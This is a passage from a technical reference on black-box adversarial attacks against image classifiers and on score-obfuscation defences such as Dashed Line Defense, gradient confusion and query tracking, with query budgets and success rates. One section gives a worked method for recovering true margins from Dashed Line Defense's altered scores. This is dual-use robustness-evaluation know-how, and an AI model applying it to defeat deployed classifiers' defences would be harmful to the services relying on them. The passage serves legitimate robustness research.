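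Query use and running time also grow much more slowly than the limit. Raising GreedyPixel's limit from 20,000 to 400,000 increases the mean number of queries by only 75% and the running time from 26.4 to 47.1 seconds per image, or from about seven hours to 13 for 1,000 images.

If the chance per query is constant, a short run is enough to estimate the budget for any success rate s:

$$Q = \frac{1}{c}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

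The results at 20,000 queries give an average of 21,920 queries per success, so a success rate of 90% should take about 50,000 queries and 99% about 101,000. The measured rates at 50,000 and 100,000 queries were 89.2% and 98.1%. The same forecasting method is inaccurate on the 64-pixel images. Extrapolating from the 10,000-query run gives about one unsolved image in 1,000 after 20,000 queries, but 12 remained. Such forecasts can help an evaluator plan a longer run but shouldn't replace it, because the images that need the most queries determine whether a classifier is robust.

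Wang and colleagues advise against simply raising the budget until the attack succeeds. They cite long running times, the risk that a deployed service blocks the attacker, and poorer image quality from the additional changes. Their figures give little support for the last reason. LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, rises from 0.0002 at 20,000 queries to 0.0005 at 400,000. On the same network, it is 0.0616 for BruSLe, which changes a few pixels to strong colours.

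### Choosing among images

With Square Attack, an attacker who doesn't care which images are misclassified can save queries by giving up on the hard ones. Suppose the attacker wants ten misclassified images from the ResNet-50. Attacking each image until it is misclassified takes about 730 queries in total. If the attacker gives up on any image that isn't misclassified within 11 queries, about half the attacks succeed, so ten successes take about 20 images and at most 220 queries.

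With GreedyPixel, the same attacker gains almost nothing by giving up early. On 224-pixel images, the attacker spends about 22,000 queries per success with a limit of 20,000 queries per image, and about 23,000 with a limit of 400,000.

The mean number of queries over all images can overstate how many an attacker needs to find adversarial examples for only some of them. The mean suits an attacker who needs one particular image, except that this attacker can't know in advance whether the image is easy to attack.

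### When the classifier sets the limit

On some classifiers, additional queries barely raise the success rate. On the three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models described earlier, GreedyPixel nearly matched white-box AutoAttack, but both attacks succeeded on only 14% to 22% of images.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, ranking the pixels by the target's own gradient had an effect similar to a larger budget on large ImageNet images, but it added at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate on the three robust models. DeCoWA, a transfer attack that sends no queries, reached success rates of 9.9%, 9.0% and 13.4% on those models. Some of its successes may be images that the models misclassified before the attack, which would be little evidence that it works. By contrast, removing the limit on epsilon raised GreedyPixel's success rates above 80% with the same number of queries.

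Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on two robust MNIST models, allowing up to a million queries per image. On the first, which had undergone standard adversarial training, Square Attack left 88.25% of images correctly classified, and the best white-box attack left 88.13%. On the second, trained with a method called TRADES, Square Attack left 92.58% and the best white-box attack left 93.33%. The second comparison shows that a model can be slightly less robust than even the best gradient-based attack indicates.

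A model that only masks its gradients can lose most of its measured accuracy when the attack effort increases. One MNIST model trained with clean logit pairing, a defence since broken, classified 62.4% of images correctly after a single run of PGD, but only 4.1% after 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced its accuracy to 6.1%. Evaluators can therefore check a robustness result by raising the budget. If accuracy keeps falling, the earlier result overstated the model's robustness because the attack's budget was too small.

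### Noise and small differences

A defender can also make the classifier's scores less useful without changing the classifier itself. The simplest way is to add random noise to the scores, which hides small differences between candidates' scores much better than large ones.

Suppose the noise on each measured margin has a standard deviation of 0.01, and changing one pixel lowers the true margin by 0.001. If the attacker queries the model once before the change and once after, they will judge its effect correctly 53% of the time. If they instead change a square of pixels that lowers the margin by 0.02, they will be correct 92% of the time. To reach 98% for the single pixel, they would have to average 800 queries for each of the two images. Search spaces in which each query makes a large change therefore have an advantage when the margins are noisy.

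Javeri and colleagues tested several score-altering defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries per image. The first three attacks had an epsilon of 0.05, and BruSLe had no such limit. Random scaling multiplies all the scores by a random factor. AAA and gradient confusion, explained below, use no randomness.

| Attack | No defence | Noise on the image | Noise on the scores | Random scaling | AAA | Gradient confusion |
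| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandits | 98.0% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 66.5% | 38.8% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| BruSLe | 79.8% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

The results for noise added to the image match the calculation. This noise does the most harm to Bandits, which estimates slopes from small test steps, and none to BruSLe, which gives pixels entirely new colours. The results for noise added to the scores match less closely, because it harms SignHunter more than Bandits. Noise also lowers the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, by 1 percentage point when added to the image and 0.6 when added to the scores.

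### Dashed Line Defense

Since an attacker can average noise away, some defences alter the scores by a fixed rule. AAA (2022) divides the range of the margin into intervals and reverses the slope inside each one, so a better candidate looks worse. An attacker can respond by keeping the candidates that look worse.

*Dashed Line Defense* tries to mislead attackers in both directions. It also uses intervals, of length τ, but switches back and forth between two rules within each interval. If B is the start of the interval and r is the distance of the true margin above B, the defence shows the attacker one of two values:

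$$\text{upper branch: } B + h\tau + (1-h)\,r, \qquad \text{lower branch: } B + h\tau - h\,r.$$

On the upper branch, the displayed margin falls when the true margin falls. On the lower branch, it rises. Narrow alternating stripes decide which branch applies. With the main settings in the paper, τ is 6, h is 0.3 and each stripe is 0.12 wide. Four successive candidates might then look like this:

| True margin | Branch | Displayed margin | Attacker's decision |
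| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.14 | upper | 4.70 | starting value |
| 4.00 | lower | 0.60 | keep |
| 3.90 | upper | 4.53 | reject |
| 3.78 | lower | 0.67 | reject |

After the second candidate, every true margin between 0 and 4 produces a displayed margin above 0.60, so the attack rejects every improvement unless a single change causes misclassification.

The paper proves a bound for a random version of the defence, which picks the upper branch with probability p. If the original margin is at least τ and no step changes it by more than s, an ordinary attack with unlimited queries succeeds with a probability of at most

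$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - s)/s \rfloor}.$$

For p = 0.5 and s = 0.5, this is one in 2,048. In practice the protection is far weaker. On a WideResNet-50, ordinary Square Attack still succeeded on 27.7% of images with 2,500 queries. Many images probably start with a margin below 6, and Square Attack's first stripes and large squares can change the margin substantially in one step.

That test used four versions of Square Attack, with an epsilon of 0.05, on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. The table shows the percentage still classified correctly after the attack. AAA has two variants, one with straight slopes and one with a sine wave.

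| Attacker's rule | No defence | Noise on the image | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep improvements only | 1.6 | 46.4 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9 | 55.5 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Also accept half of the worse candidates | 36.4 | 52.8 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 56.7 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

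Reversing the search direction defeats the linear AAA but not Dashed Line Defense. Of the four attacks tested on Dashed Line Defense, the most effective is simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates often at first and less often later. Under this attack, the model still classifies 60.9% of images correctly, which *Dashed Line Defense* treats as the worst case.

But simulated annealing is a weak attack even without a defence, leaving accuracy at 58.1%. At its starting temperature of 25, it accepts a candidate that looks worse by 5 with 82% probability, which is close to a random walk. The 60.9% figure therefore mostly reflects how little the attack uses the scores.

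An attacker who knows τ and h can recover the true margin exactly from the displayed one. The lower branch only produces values in the bottom 30% of each interval and the upper branch only produces values in the top 70%, so the displayed margin shows which branch produced it. In the example, 0.60 is below 1.8 and must come from the lower branch, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.00. A displayed margin of 4.53 comes from the upper branch, so the true margin is (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.90. This inversion is original to this reference, and the paper's four attackers don't attempt it. How easily an outsider could estimate τ and h is a separate question.

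The paper acknowledges another weakness in the random version. An attacker can submit the same image until both values have appeared, then use the larger one, which always comes from the upper branch. With p = 0.5 this takes three queries on average (the paper's formula gives five). The recommended version is therefore deterministic.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues choose the altered scores separately for each image. Their defence computes how the class scores respond to the pixels and looks for a probability vector p̃, close to the true vector p, that makes the slope of the displayed margin L̃ point away from the slope of the true margin L:

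$$\min_{\tilde p}\;\langle \nabla L,\, \nabla \tilde L\rangle \qquad \text{subject to } \|\tilde p - p\|_1 \le 0.5.$$

The defence leaves the top class unchanged. On ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 class probabilities to save time, then rescales the whole vector.

For very small steps in random directions, the attacker provably accepts or rejects a step wrongly with a probability of at least θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two slopes. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25° to 28°, which corresponds to mistakes in about 15% of decisions. For AAA, the average angle was 8° to 10°, which corresponds to mistakes in about 5%.

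An angle of 25° to 28° seems too small to explain the results. On a linear loss, an attacker who followed the displayed slope would still make about nine tenths of the possible progress, yet Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. Square Attack takes large steps, and the defence may distort the differences between distant images more than it distorts the local slope. Javeri and colleagues say the angles don't establish the cause.

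With the defence, Square Attack's successes took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without it, so at most one success in nine can have taken 100 queries or more. For this attack and network, the success curve is nearly flat long before the budget of 1,000, and more queries would probably add little. On the ImageNet ViT-B/16, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but the successes averaged 257 queries, so many came late and a larger budget would probably produce more. AAA did better than gradient confusion on that network, holding Square Attack's success rate to 26.7%.

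Javeri and colleagues then tested two adaptive attacks on the ViT-B/16. One averages ten query responses and succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other reverses direction when it gets stuck and succeeded on 30.1%. They take 30.1% as the worst case, but the ordinary attack had already succeeded on 33.8%. Neither adaptive attack is a strong test of the defence, because both did worse than the ordinary attack and averaging can't help against a defence without randomness.

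### What these defences leave exposed

Both new defences preserve the predicted label, so an attacker who ignores the scores faces an undefended classifier. *Dashed Line Defense* states that label-only attacks are outside its scope. Three such attacks, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack, each succeeded on at least 89% of ImageNet images on a ResNet-50 within 1,000 queries at an epsilon of 0.05. With gradient confusion on a ResNet-50, Javeri and colleagues report much lower success rates for two score-based attacks, 35.7% for Bandits and 20.2% for SignHunter, also with 1,000 queries. In practice, the defence removes the advantage a capable attacker gets from scores, which in the earlier comparison was a factor of two or three in the average number of queries.

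Altering the scores also makes them less reliable for honest users. Dashed Line Defense can change the margin by up to 6. If the scores are logits, the raw values from which a network computes probabilities, a class about 400 times as probable as the second class could appear nearly tied with it. Gradient confusion moved about 29 percentage points of probability between classes on average, roughly twice as much as AAA. The sum of the absolute changes averaged 0.58, above the limit of 0.5, perhaps because of the final rescaling. Gradient confusion also needs access to the model's gradients and adds about 15% to the computing time, while Dashed Line Defense needs only the scores and takes almost no time.

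### Query tracking

A service can instead try to limit the number of queries an attacker can make. It keeps a compact record of recent queries, compares each new image with the stored ones, and blocks or misleads users who send too many nearly identical images. This also works against label-only attacks, because it depends on what the attacker sends, not on what the service returns. *Dashed Line Defense* notes that tracking forces attackers to use fewer queries, even if that takes more computing time.

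The protection that query tracking gives depends on how quickly an attack's success rate rises with the number of queries. A system that reacted after 50 similar queries would stop GreedyPixel on nearly every 224-pixel image, but Square Attack would already have succeeded on more than half of the images against an ordinary ResNet-50 at an epsilon of 0.05. Adaptive attackers have also made query tracking less effective.
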